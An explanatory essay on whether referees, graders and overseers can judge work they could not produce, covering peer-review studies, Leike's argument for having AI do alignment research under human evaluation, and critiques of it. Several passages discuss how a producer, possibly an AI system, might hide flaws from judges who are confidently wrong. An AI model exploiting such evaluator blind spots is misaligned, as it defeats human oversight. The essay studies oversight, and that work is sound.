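# Can referees, graders and editors reliably judge work they could not have produced?

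## What it means to judge work above one's own level

Journal referees, competition graders and editors regularly judge work that they could not have produced. Referees advise journals on whether to publish papers, graders score contestants' answers, and editors choose among manuscripts, all without having to show that they could have done the work themselves.

One well-documented case is Yitang Zhang's paper on gaps between prime numbers, which the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject, received in April 2013. Zhang was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire whom specialists barely knew. He had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians had long believed that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but primes become rarer among large numbers, and nobody had been able to prove that infinitely many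 pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other.

The referees were John Friedlander of the University of Toronto and Henryk Iwaniec of Rutgers. In the 1980s, with Enrico Bombieri, they had developed one of the tools that Zhang used. In 2005 three other mathematicians, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım, showed that a slightly stronger theorem about how evenly primes spread out would settle the problem. The 1980s tool looked like the way to prove it. Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) quotes the number theorist Andrew Granville on what followed: "The big experts in the area tried and failed." The tool was too rigid until Zhang found out how to make it flexible.

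According to Friedlander's *Prime Numbers* (2015), every expert the journal asked to referee the proof thought it might well be right but suggested that somebody else check it. Friedlander and Iwaniec also refused at first. They agreed on May 4, spent long days in Princeton going through every line, and sent their report on May 8, two weeks after Friedlander had first glanced at the paper. Iwaniec told Wilkinson (*The Pursuit of Beauty*, 2015) that they had first looked for the central idea, then checked whether the pieces connected, and only then gone line by line. They reported that they had "found it very difficult to spot even the smallest slip".

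A *judge* here is anyone who evaluates a piece of work, such as a referee, a grader, an editor, a jury member, or a person rating the output of an AI system. The *producer* is the person or system that made it. One piece of work can have several judges, some of whom evaluate it less directly than others. Nicholas Katz, who edited the *Annals*, told Wilkinson that when he could not evaluate a paper off the top of his head, his role was "to know whom to ask".

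### Above the judge and above the field

Work is *above the judge* when the judge could not have made it but others in the field could. Zhang's proof was above its referees, though we can only infer this from eight years of failed attempts by people with their skills. The theorem was within reach of others in the field, since Zhang had proved it and within months James Maynard, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, proved it again in what the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* calls "a much more elementary way".

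Work is *above the field* when no human could have made it, or when none had managed it despite serious effort. Under the second condition, work stops being above the field once a human manages it. If a machine had submitted Zhang's paper in April 2013, it would have counted as above the field until Maynard's proof that autumn. Friedlander and Iwaniec could still have checked it by the same method, probably in the same few days. People can therefore sometimes check work that is above the field, but they lose some of the help that judges normally have.

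The most obvious help for someone judging work above their own level is a more capable colleague. An editor who cannot follow a proof sends it to someone who can, and a referee who gets stuck can call a specialist. But when the work is beyond everyone in the field, there is no more capable human to ask.

Comparison with earlier masterpieces also helps readers judge poetry they could not have written. The poet and critic Matthew Arnold, in *The Study of Poetry* (1880), advised readers to keep lines by Homer, Dante, Shakespeare and Milton in their heads and apply them "as a touchstone to other poetry". A French critic had praised the *Chanson de Roland*, a medieval French epic, in terms fit for Homer. Arnold set four lines of it beside two from the *Iliad* and judged that the French poem belonged to a lower order. The only check he offered on that judgment was the reader's own tact. The method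 is also designed to measure how far a poem falls short of the masters, and it is hard to see how it could be used to recognize a poem that went well past all of them.

Settled standards are more reliable, at least in mathematics. In *Ramanujan*, a book of lectures, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy (1940) argued that mathematicians can recognise a proof when they see one, even if they do not exactly understand what a proof is. Whether a line follows from those before it does not depend on who wrote it or whether the reader would have thought of it. Standards for what is important, elegant or promising are much looser, and people formed them by looking at human work.

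Judges also rely on what they know about who produced the work. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, then a clerk in Madras, sent Hardy a letter of theorems, almost all without proofs. Hardy recalled that some of the formulas defeated him completely. He decided that they had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He also decided that the writer must be honest, because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. He was right about Ramanujan, but both arguments depend on knowing what sorts of people exist and how common they are, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new AI system.

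### Four tasks that "evaluating" covers

The word "evaluate" covers at least four tasks:

- finding an error, which means pointing to the place where the work goes wrong;
- deciding whether work passes a threshold, such as a journal's standard for publication or the pass mark in an exam;
- ranking pieces of work that are all good;
- recognising the best, meaning the one or two pieces that will matter most.

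A judge can be good at one of these and poor at another. Hardy saw at a glance that the strangest of Ramanujan's formulas were the work of a mathematician of the highest class, but he could not tell from that impression which individual statements were correct. Of the fifteen that he later reprinted as a fair sample, one is false and another, as Ramanujan stated it, is misleading. Hardy counted both as further evidence of Ramanujan's powers, and the false one led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

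Finding an error also differs from the other tasks because a judge who finds one can show it to other people, which usually settles the matter. A careful search that finds no errors doesn't prove the work is correct, and how much evidence it provides depends on how good the judge is at finding them.

Journals can also screen out weaker articles yet fail to recognize the best ones. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports a study in which Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto and his colleagues traced 1,008 articles submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62, which on average drew more citations than the 757 rejected articles that other journals later published, so the decisions had some value as a threshold. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to a referee.

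Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found something similar at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose 2014 programme they had chaired. Reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but did correlate with citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of merit, and a rejected paper may improve before it appears elsewhere, so neither study proves that the judges overlooked quality already present in the submissions. But a journal's success at rejecting weak papers does not show that it can identify the strongest ones.

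### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is how closely independent judges' verdicts on the same work match each other. *Accuracy* is how closely those verdicts match an independent standard, such as a known error, a later result or a computer-checked proof. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs only a second judge.

Two graders can agree with each other and both be wrong. Suppose each marks the same ten solutions to an algebra problem, and every solution divides by a quantity that can be zero, which ruins the argument. Both graders learned the problem from a model answer that makes the same mistake, so they pass all ten. Cortes and Lawrence give a simpler example, in which two committees accept papers by their number of references. The committees would be perfectly consistent but would not be choosing correctly.

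Disagreement is more informative, because if a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two judges split on it, one of them is wrong. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review the same 166 NeurIPS submissions, and the committees disagreed on 43. If each paper had a correct decision, at least 43 of the 332 verdicts were wrong, or about 13%. There may have been more errors, because both committees could have been wrong about some of the 123 papers they agreed on. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports about the same proportion from a repeat in 2021.

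Cortes and Lawrence warn conferences against pushing reviewers to agree. Some errors are inevitable, and if every reviewer makes the same ones, a whole type of paper may never be accepted. When errors differ between reviewers, such a paper at least has a chance on its next submission.

Even a careful verdict from the best available judges can be wrong. After the *Annals* had accepted Zhang's paper, Goldston (2013) wrote in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes* that mathematicians still needed to examine the proof widely for errors before they could completely accept it as correct, which he expected to take a few months. Maynard's later proof provided an independent check on the theorem. It took a different route and did not use the advanced results on primes at the centre of Zhang's argument, so a hidden flaw in that part of Zhang's proof would no longer have put the theorem in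 doubt.

### How many accepted papers are sound

A *false acceptance* passes flawed work, and a *false rejection* turns down sound work. How much damage each does depends on the judge and, more than many people expect, on how much of the submitted work is sound.

If 20 of 100 submissions are sound and 80 are unsound, a referee who accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones will accept 16 of each. Half of the 32 papers the journal publishes will then be unsound, and the referee will have rejected 4 sound ones. The referee will have given the right verdict on 80 of the 100 papers, the same number as a referee who rejected everything unread.

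With the same referee and a different mix of submissions, the result changes a great deal:

| Sound papers per 100 submitted | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Unsound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 83% |

If a fraction p of submissions is sound, the unsound share of what this referee accepts is (1 − p) / (1 + 3p). When only 5 submissions in 100 are sound, the referee would have to accept only about 4% of unsound papers, instead of 20%, for half of the accepted papers to be sound.

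Experienced judges seem to reason this way without doing the arithmetic. The *Annals* has an archive full of false proofs of famous conjectures. Iwaniec told Wilkinson that his first thought on seeing a paper by an unknown author was "So many claims have become wrong," and he considered putting it off. That was sensible given how often such papers are wrong, but here it would have delayed a correct proof.

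A second referee can help, but how much depends on whether the two referees' errors are independent. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 submissions were sound. If the journal prints only papers that both referees accept, and their errors are independent, it prints about 13 sound papers and 3 unsound ones. The unsound share falls from 50% to 20%, but the journal also rejects about three more sound papers. If the referees make all the same errors, like the graders with the faulty model answer, the journal prints the same 32 papers as it would with one referee, 16 of them unsound.

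AI developers care about this because they rely partly on human verdicts to train and check their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answers they rate highly. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems smarter than humans, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that this method "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing in detail". He expected human judges to miss important bugs once AI systems were doing large amounts of research, and he put his hopes in *scalable oversight*, a family of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. Human verdicts are also used to test finished work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits one AI system with six solutions to research problems because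 a majority of assessors accepted them. People who have to check thousands of candidate proofs from an AI system, few of them sound, are in the bottom row of the table. Whether they can cope depends a good deal on whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, as is popularly claimed.

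## The view that checking work is easier than producing it

Leike argued for this view in a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to take over most *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, while humans evaluated the results. The plan only helps if evaluating the research is easier than doing it. Leike thought it was, since he believed that "evaluation is easier than generation" in most fields.

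Most of Leike's examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match and who is playing well, though hardly any of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and he argued that if those judgements were worthless, firms might as well promote and fire people at random.

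Leike also included academic review. He estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reach the same decision 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept one paper in 16 and both reject nine in 16, so they would agree 62.5% of the time. Leike also cited 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highest. But few papers get that rating, and if the figure covers all submissions, two committees would agree on most of them just by giving the rating rarely. Reviewers do seem to detect some of a paper's quality in about a hundredth of the time it took to write, but less than these percentages suggest.

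Leike named some exceptions himself. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is also easy to *hash* a picture of a dog, that is, run it through a program that turns any file into a short code, but nobody can tell from the code alone that it came from a picture of a dog. If the producer also hands over the picture, the judge can hash it and compare the codes, so how hard a piece of work is to check can depend a lot on what comes with it.

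### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

In his February 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike added a step to the argument. Programmers are not very good at finding all the bugs in a large program. But if someone tells them that a particular input makes a particular line do the wrong thing, they can look at the line and check. People can therefore confirm bugs that they would never have found. Leike hoped to use this by having AI systems search for flaws while humans confirmed them.

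As he acknowledged, the assistant may miss some bugs too. A judge who has confirmed ten bugs knows that the program had those ten, but knows much less about whether there is an eleventh. To pass the program as sound, the judge has to trust that the assistant's search was thorough.

Leike claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. If it did not, he argued, a researcher who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince anyone, because others would find the solution as hard to evaluate as to invent. Every AI developer would then have to solve the problem separately. He found this prospect "kind of rough and also weird".

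This is a good argument that researchers can evaluate each other's work to some extent, since they do build on each other's results, but it is a much weaker argument about how well they evaluate it. Researchers often spend years using a result before they are sure of it, and they know a good deal about the colleague who produced it. Leike also said the principle could be weaker when the producer sets out to mislead the judge or when the judge can't test the work. He thought that if a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

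### The analogy with P versus NP

Leike's most formal example comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

In a puzzle called subset-sum, you get 30 whole numbers and a target, and you have to find some of the numbers that add up to the target. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible subsets. If you try them one at a time, you may have to go through nearly all of them. But if someone gives you a subset, you can check it with at most 29 additions.

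A set of 60 numbers has more than a billion billion subsets, while checking one takes at most 59 additions. Some search methods are much faster than trying every subset. With 30 numbers, for example, you can split them into two groups of 15, list the 32,768 possible sums from each group, and look for a pair, one from each list, that adds up to the target. But the lists still double in length with every two numbers added.

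Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In subset-sum, the question is whether any subset of the given numbers adds up to the target, and a subset that does is the proof.

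Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the proof. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. If some aren't, then subset-sum is quick to check but not quick to solve, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving everything in NP.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a housing office that has 100 dormitory places for 400 students and a list of pairs who must not both get one. Checking a colleague's proposed selection of 100 students means looking at 4,950 pairs, but the number of possible selections has 97 digits.

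Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, November 24, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns computations built from addition and multiplication. P versus NP itself remains open, as *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, November 28, 2026) noted.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would have less bearing on refereeing than people tend to assume. The quick check in subset-sum works when the answer is yes. If someone claims that *no* subset of the 30 numbers adds up to the target, no list of 29 additions can confirm it, and nobody knows a short proof that would work for such claims in general. Reporting an error in a paper is like claiming that a subset exists, while reporting that there are no errors is much closer to claiming that none does.

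### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the analogy fails at an earlier point, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would mean that some of those problems have solutions that are hard to find. It would not show that checking is easy for work in general.

His counterexample is a problem where producing is easier than checking. You can easily write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, by having it print "hello" and do nothing else. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will halt, the program loops forever,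 and if it predicts that the program will run forever, the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but we can still tell that a program that only prints "hello" does. The replies under Wentworth's article started from this point. One commenter compared the problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile and see that it is tall enough. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, if you order a program that halts and receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one, you can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

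Referees do this whenever they ask an author to spell out a step. It's a good policy, but it leads judges to reject some sound work in order to avoid accepting unsound work. Leike accepted that tradeoff in his essay. He imagined an AI system whose program relies on a hunch that some large number is prime. If the system can't give evidence for the hunch, he wrote, people should throw the program out, even though the number may well be prime. Judges could end up rejecting much of the sound work that is beyond the field's abilities, since there may be no version of it that a human would find clear.

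The reply to the sand-pile example was that asking again only helps judges who notice they are unsure, and a producer may be looking for cases where the judge is confident and wrong. The commenter answered that such flaws are usually easy to see once someone points them out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could follow the tricks quickly with an explanation.

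The other side found the shortage of counterexamples unconvincing, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that they could not recognize even when someone pointed them out. The commenter suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes clear. For example, if nobody can follow Alice's argument that a program is insecure, she can demonstrate it by breaking in. That looks like the right way to settle the dispute.

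### Flaws that buyers do not know to look for

Wentworth has also disputed the everyday examples. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looked around his house at objects such as the keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expected that if he researched one in depth, he would usually find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. He would have missed it in the shop because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI systems. He was guessing what he would find, and a proper survey of household goods would be expensive.

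In the comments, Wentworth gave further examples in which the judge has no precise standard to check the work against. He could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, even with unlimited computing power, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. If a contractor sends him a large amount of code, he could in principle use software to prove that it does what he wants, but stating exactly what he wants would take as much work as writing the code.

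One critic replied that Wentworth was attacking the idea that checking is *easy*, whereas Leike and others say that it is *easier* than producing. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator are a reason to build your own only if you would do better from scratch than by looking for the flaws.

That is a fair defense of buying refrigerators, but whether it also defends a journal or an AI company depends on how many mistakes they can tolerate. The referee in the earlier example accepts 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. Judging papers this way may be far easier than writing them, but when only 5 submissions in 100 are sound, 83% of the papers the referee accepts are unsound.

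### What makes some work easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorted tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with doing them. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people, but finding out whether it is would take years.

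Wei pointed out that preparation can change which group a task falls into. With an answer key, a grader can check the final answer to a competition problem at a glance. With a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it. But whoever writes the key or the tests needs to know what to test for. Wei's own example of an easy check is a layperson trying out a website like Instagram. The layperson can tell whether photos load but not whether strangers can read private messages.

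He listed five properties that make a task easy to verify for the purpose of training AI:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks quality;
- the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem that has all five. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, a type of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles by guessing and checking on a large scale. An answer could be better than anything others in the field could produce and still be easy to check, because a judge only has to confirm that the small hexagons fit and measure the large one. This check doesn't show that no smaller hexagon would work.

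Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, holds a narrower view than Leike's. He thinks the gap between recognizing good work and producing it varies by field. It is largest in mathematics, and very large in physics and computer science even when nobody has stated the problem formally. It is small in some other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements. He puts alignment research somewhere in the middle, with some strands much easier to evaluate than others.

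Wentworth agrees that fields differ and offers an explanation. He argues that evaluation is easy where people have already found precise and robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment research doesn't have them yet. Christiano replied that recognizing a good definition is much easier than coming up with one. Both could be right. Mathematicians took a long time to find some of the basic definitions they now teach to undergraduates, but it's easier to see that a definition was the right one after a century of using it.

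### Judging AI research by its results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these distinctions to AI research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separated judging work by its content (output-focused evaluation) from judging it by how it was produced (process-focused evaluation). People normally use both. A scientist reading a colleague's paper, for example, usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI system, that evidence may be missing, so evaluators have to rely more on the content.

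Carlsmith then argued that how well people can judge the content depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text, and anyone can see whether the number improved. In what he calls normal science, people must interpret results and choose the next experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments, and their record is fairly strong. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people think and argue without ever seeing the answer, and their record is much weaker.

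He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, and he is optimistic that humans can evaluate it when AI systems do it. Anthropic has since published an example in which AI agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery. The researchers measured what fraction of the gap between a model's initial score and a perfect score each method closed, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The researchers could read the scores without being able to invent the method, but they also had to decide whether the tests measured what they cared about, which is harder to judge.

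Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether there is a bus in a photograph. They worry about the ones where human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could keep testing. If people wrongly judged a powerful AI system to be safe, the mistake could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

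Leike has moved some way towards this position. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that his team, by then at Anthropic, had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He still thinks people can measure progress in many areas of alignment research, and could make up for poor judgement elsewhere by having AI systems try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

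Even in normal science, spotting bad work may not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a paper takes months or years to write but only a couple of hours to judge. The AI safety researcher Aaron Scher suspected that people who say this are remembering times they correctly recognized a bad paper. That doesn't show they can tell acceptable papers from good ones, or good ones from excellent ones, as someone choosing which research to build on must. The NeurIPS results fit his suspicion, since reviewers' scores there did not predict citations among accepted papers.

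Scher thinks it very likely that evaluating AI-produced research will be at least slightly easier than doing it, but he is much less sure that the advantage will be large enough for a plan like Leike's to work.

### What evidence would favour each side

Studies with known answers test Leike's view better than measurements of time saved, because everyone agrees that reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it. If researchers plant errors in sound work and judges find most of them with few false alarms, that supports his view, especially if judges who could not have done the work find nearly as many as those who could. His argument about confirming bugs needs a separate test, in which judges have to tell real flaws from invented ones.

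If Wentworth is right, competent judges will miss a large share of the planted errors, and several judges will tend to miss the same ones. Serious flaws will often be found only when somebody uses the work. Judges who are mostly unsure about the flawed work they pass can ask for a clearer version, as the sand-pile reply recommends, but that advice won't help judges who are as confident about flawed work as about sound work.

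Christiano would expect judges to do much better on proofs than on work with no settled standard. High accuracy in mathematics would support both his view and Leike's, so only results from less exact fields could distinguish between them. Testing Scher's doubt would require comparing how judges rank work they all agree is sound with how important other people later consider it.

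## The views that judging needs the maker's skill, or a skill of its own

How easy a piece of work is to check also depends on who checks it. Leike took it for granted that football spectators can judge players they could never replace. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, psychologists then at Cornell University, argued that in many fields such judging shouldn't work, because people need the same knowledge to recognise good work as to do it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think people can learn to judge a field by spending years talking with those who work in it, without learning to do the work.

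Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave grammar as an example. You need to know the same rules to write a grammatical sentence and to recognize an ungrammatical one. People who don't know the rules will make mistakes and fail to notice mistakes, whether their own or anyone else's.

The paper is famous for finding that people who do badly at a task tend to greatly overestimate how well they did, which psychologists now call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The evidence about judging other people comes from its third study.

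### Weak and strong students as graders

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the students chose whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. The bottom quarter averaged 9.2 correct answers and the top quarter 16.4.

Four to six weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back, and each graded five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were correct on each. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole group.

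For each grader, Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the five estimates and the five true scores. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rose exactly in line with the scores, and 0 means no such relationship. The top students averaged 0.66 and the bottom students 0.37. Over the five tests, the top students' estimates were off by a total of 9.2 questions (just under 2 per test) and the bottom students' by 17.4 (about 3.5 per test).

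The graders then saw their own tests again and rated themselves a second time:

| Self-rating | Before grading | After grading | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: percentile for grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 | 10.1 |
| Bottom quarter: percentile on the test | 60.5 | 65.4 | 10.1 |
| Bottom quarter: questions right | 12.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Top quarter: percentile for grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 | 88.7 |
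| Top quarter: percentile on the test | 69.5 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Top quarter: questions right | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

The top students already knew roughly how many questions they had got right, but they wrongly assumed that everyone else had done about as well. They partly corrected this mistake once they saw the other tests. The bottom students saw tests that were mostly better than their own but showed no sign of learning from them, and the small changes in their ratings could easily be chance.

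The study was small and left out the middle half of the class. Doing and judging were also almost the same task, because students had to recognise correct grammar both to take the test and to grade it, and nobody had to write a sentence. The result is therefore good evidence that judges need knowledge, but weaker evidence on whether they need to be able to produce the work.

Kruger and Dunning accepted that people can sometimes judge work they couldn't produce. Basketball coaches understand the game but often can't dunk, and appraisers of fine calligraphy know they don't have the steady hand to produce it. Kruger and Dunning limited their claim to fields where doing well depends mostly on knowing the rules. Research mathematics may not be one of those fields. Friedlander and Iwaniec knew enough to check every line of Zhang's proof but hadn't found it themselves, so finding it must have taken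 more than the knowledge needed to check it.

Kruger and Dunning's fourth study tested whether teaching people the relevant knowledge makes them better judges. They gave 140 students ten puzzles about cards. In a typical puzzle, the cards showed A, 7, B and 4, and the rule was that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break it. The bottom quarter averaged 0.3 correct answers out of ten. Kruger and Dunning then gave half the students, chosen at random, a ten-minute lesson in this kind of reasoning, and asked everyone to mark their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't.

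So ten minutes of teaching turned very bad judges into good ones, at least of their own work on one narrow kind of puzzle. The lesson presumably also taught them to solve the puzzles, so this study doesn't separate skill at judging from skill at solving either.

### How exceptional work can look average

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, later argued that the problem affects everyone who judges people more skilled than themselves. He called it the problem of the "flawed evaluator". In his view, most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius and superior ideas. He added that pooling many people's judgements can mislead when too few of them can identify the best idea.

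He described some of the data in a SmartPlanet *Q&A*. His team tested people on logical reasoning and then showed them tests that other students had completed, some of them terrible and some perfect. The judges could spot a poor performer who had, say, 4 of the 20 questions right. But they thought people with perfect scores had only 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates didn't make them more accurate.

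Dunning's explanation was that judges mark an answer wrong when it differs from their own. If so, a judge who would get 12 of the 20 questions right would give a perfect test 12, because its answers differ from hers on the other 8. If each question has five options, someone who guesses at random would match about 4 of her answers and also get about 4 right. Judges would therefore agree about the guesser, but each would give the perfect test the score they would have got themselves.

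This judge may still rank people correctly. If someone else gets 16 right and makes mistakes unrelated to hers, she will give that person about 10, which is below the 12 she gives the perfect test. But if the other person's four mistakes are all ones she makes too, their answers agree on 16 questions, and she ranks the flawed test well above the perfect one. A field where everyone learned from the same textbooks could easily have this problem.

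Dunning's result is probably a better guide to judging bare answers than to judging work that shows its steps. A judge who disagrees with a line in a proof can read the reasons for it and change her mind, but a multiple-choice answer comes with no argument for her to read.

Judges also tend not to know what they have missed. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, described an experiment in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies where the researchers had planted different numbers of flaws. Students who missed more flaws did not rate their performance lower. When they learned what they had missed, they lowered their opinion of their skills in general, but not of the skills they used in their own research.

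The same chapter includes a study in which first-year nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. Of the mistakes their instructors saw, the students caught 92% of those with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs. Both kinds were on the same video, and nearly all the students knew what to look for with gloves.

More knowledge may help judges mainly by making them better at rejecting bad work. In a 2025 talk, printed in Dunning and Patton's *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning described research in which people read scientific headlines and decided whether they were true. Half of them saw statements such as "Fat contains more calories than pure alcohol", and the other half saw the reverse. People called the statements true too often. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting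 false ones. If refereeing works the same way, more knowledge will reduce referees' false acceptances more than their false rejections.

### Whether the effect is a statistical artefact

Critics have argued that the Dunning–Kruger effect comes from the way researchers analyse the data. An article in Social Science Space describes how its author and colleagues gave 1,154 invented people random test scores and random self-ratings. They found the same pattern, even though no psychological process had produced the data.

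Random self-ratings average around the 50th percentile in every group, so the worst scorers appear to overrate themselves and the best appear to underrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection. They argued that this effect would make the errors equally large at both ends, but they had found much larger errors at the bottom.

But most people also think they are above average, which makes the errors unequal. On average, the 84 grammar students placed their test performance at the 68th percentile. If they had all given that answer, the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by 58 percentile points and the top quarter underrated themselves by 21. The actual errors were 51 and 19. The students seem to have had little idea of how they compared with each other, and this was nearly as true of the best as of the worst.

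Scientific American made a similar point about the logic test in the original paper. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter about 17, but both groups guessed that they had got about 14 right.

Dunning replied in his 2025 talk that established methods can correct for the statistical problem, and that researchers who know them have examined the effect. Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič (2024), in *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*, mention one set of studies that corrected for measurement error and found only minor changes. The argument about self-assessment continues.

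The artefact mostly doesn't matter for judgements of other people. It arises when researchers use the same test score both to sort people into groups and to measure how wrong their self-ratings are. When the students graded other people's tests, Kruger and Dunning compared their estimates with those people's scores. If everyone had graded at random, the average correlation would have been about 0 in both groups, so random grading can't explain a difference between 0.37 and 0.66. Luck on the first test would have put a few capable students in the bottom group and a few weak ones in the top group, which would have made the difference smaller.

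Dunning's finding about perfect scores is more open to objection. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so every error must be an underestimate, and an unsure judge might sensibly guess near the average. But unsure judges should also overestimate the worst tests, and according to Dunning, the judges got those about right. Judges who mark against their own answers would produce both results.

### Learning a field by talking about it

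In 1972, Collins started interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s, he went to most of their conferences and workshops for about a decade. He writes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but that he could discuss the physics over lunch and do "a pretty good job of it".

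Collins and Evans call this ability *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in a field's talk and standards, which doesn't require the ability to do its work. They call the ability to do the work *contributory expertise*. People who have it normally have interactional expertise too, but they think someone can acquire interactional expertise without it, through years of conversation with specialists. Reading the papers isn't enough, because much of what specialists know never gets into print.

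Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea partly to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, but Sacks reported that she spoke completely fluently about a world she had hardly been able to handle. Collins and Evans admit that his account is not reliable evidence, since he wrote it for another purpose.

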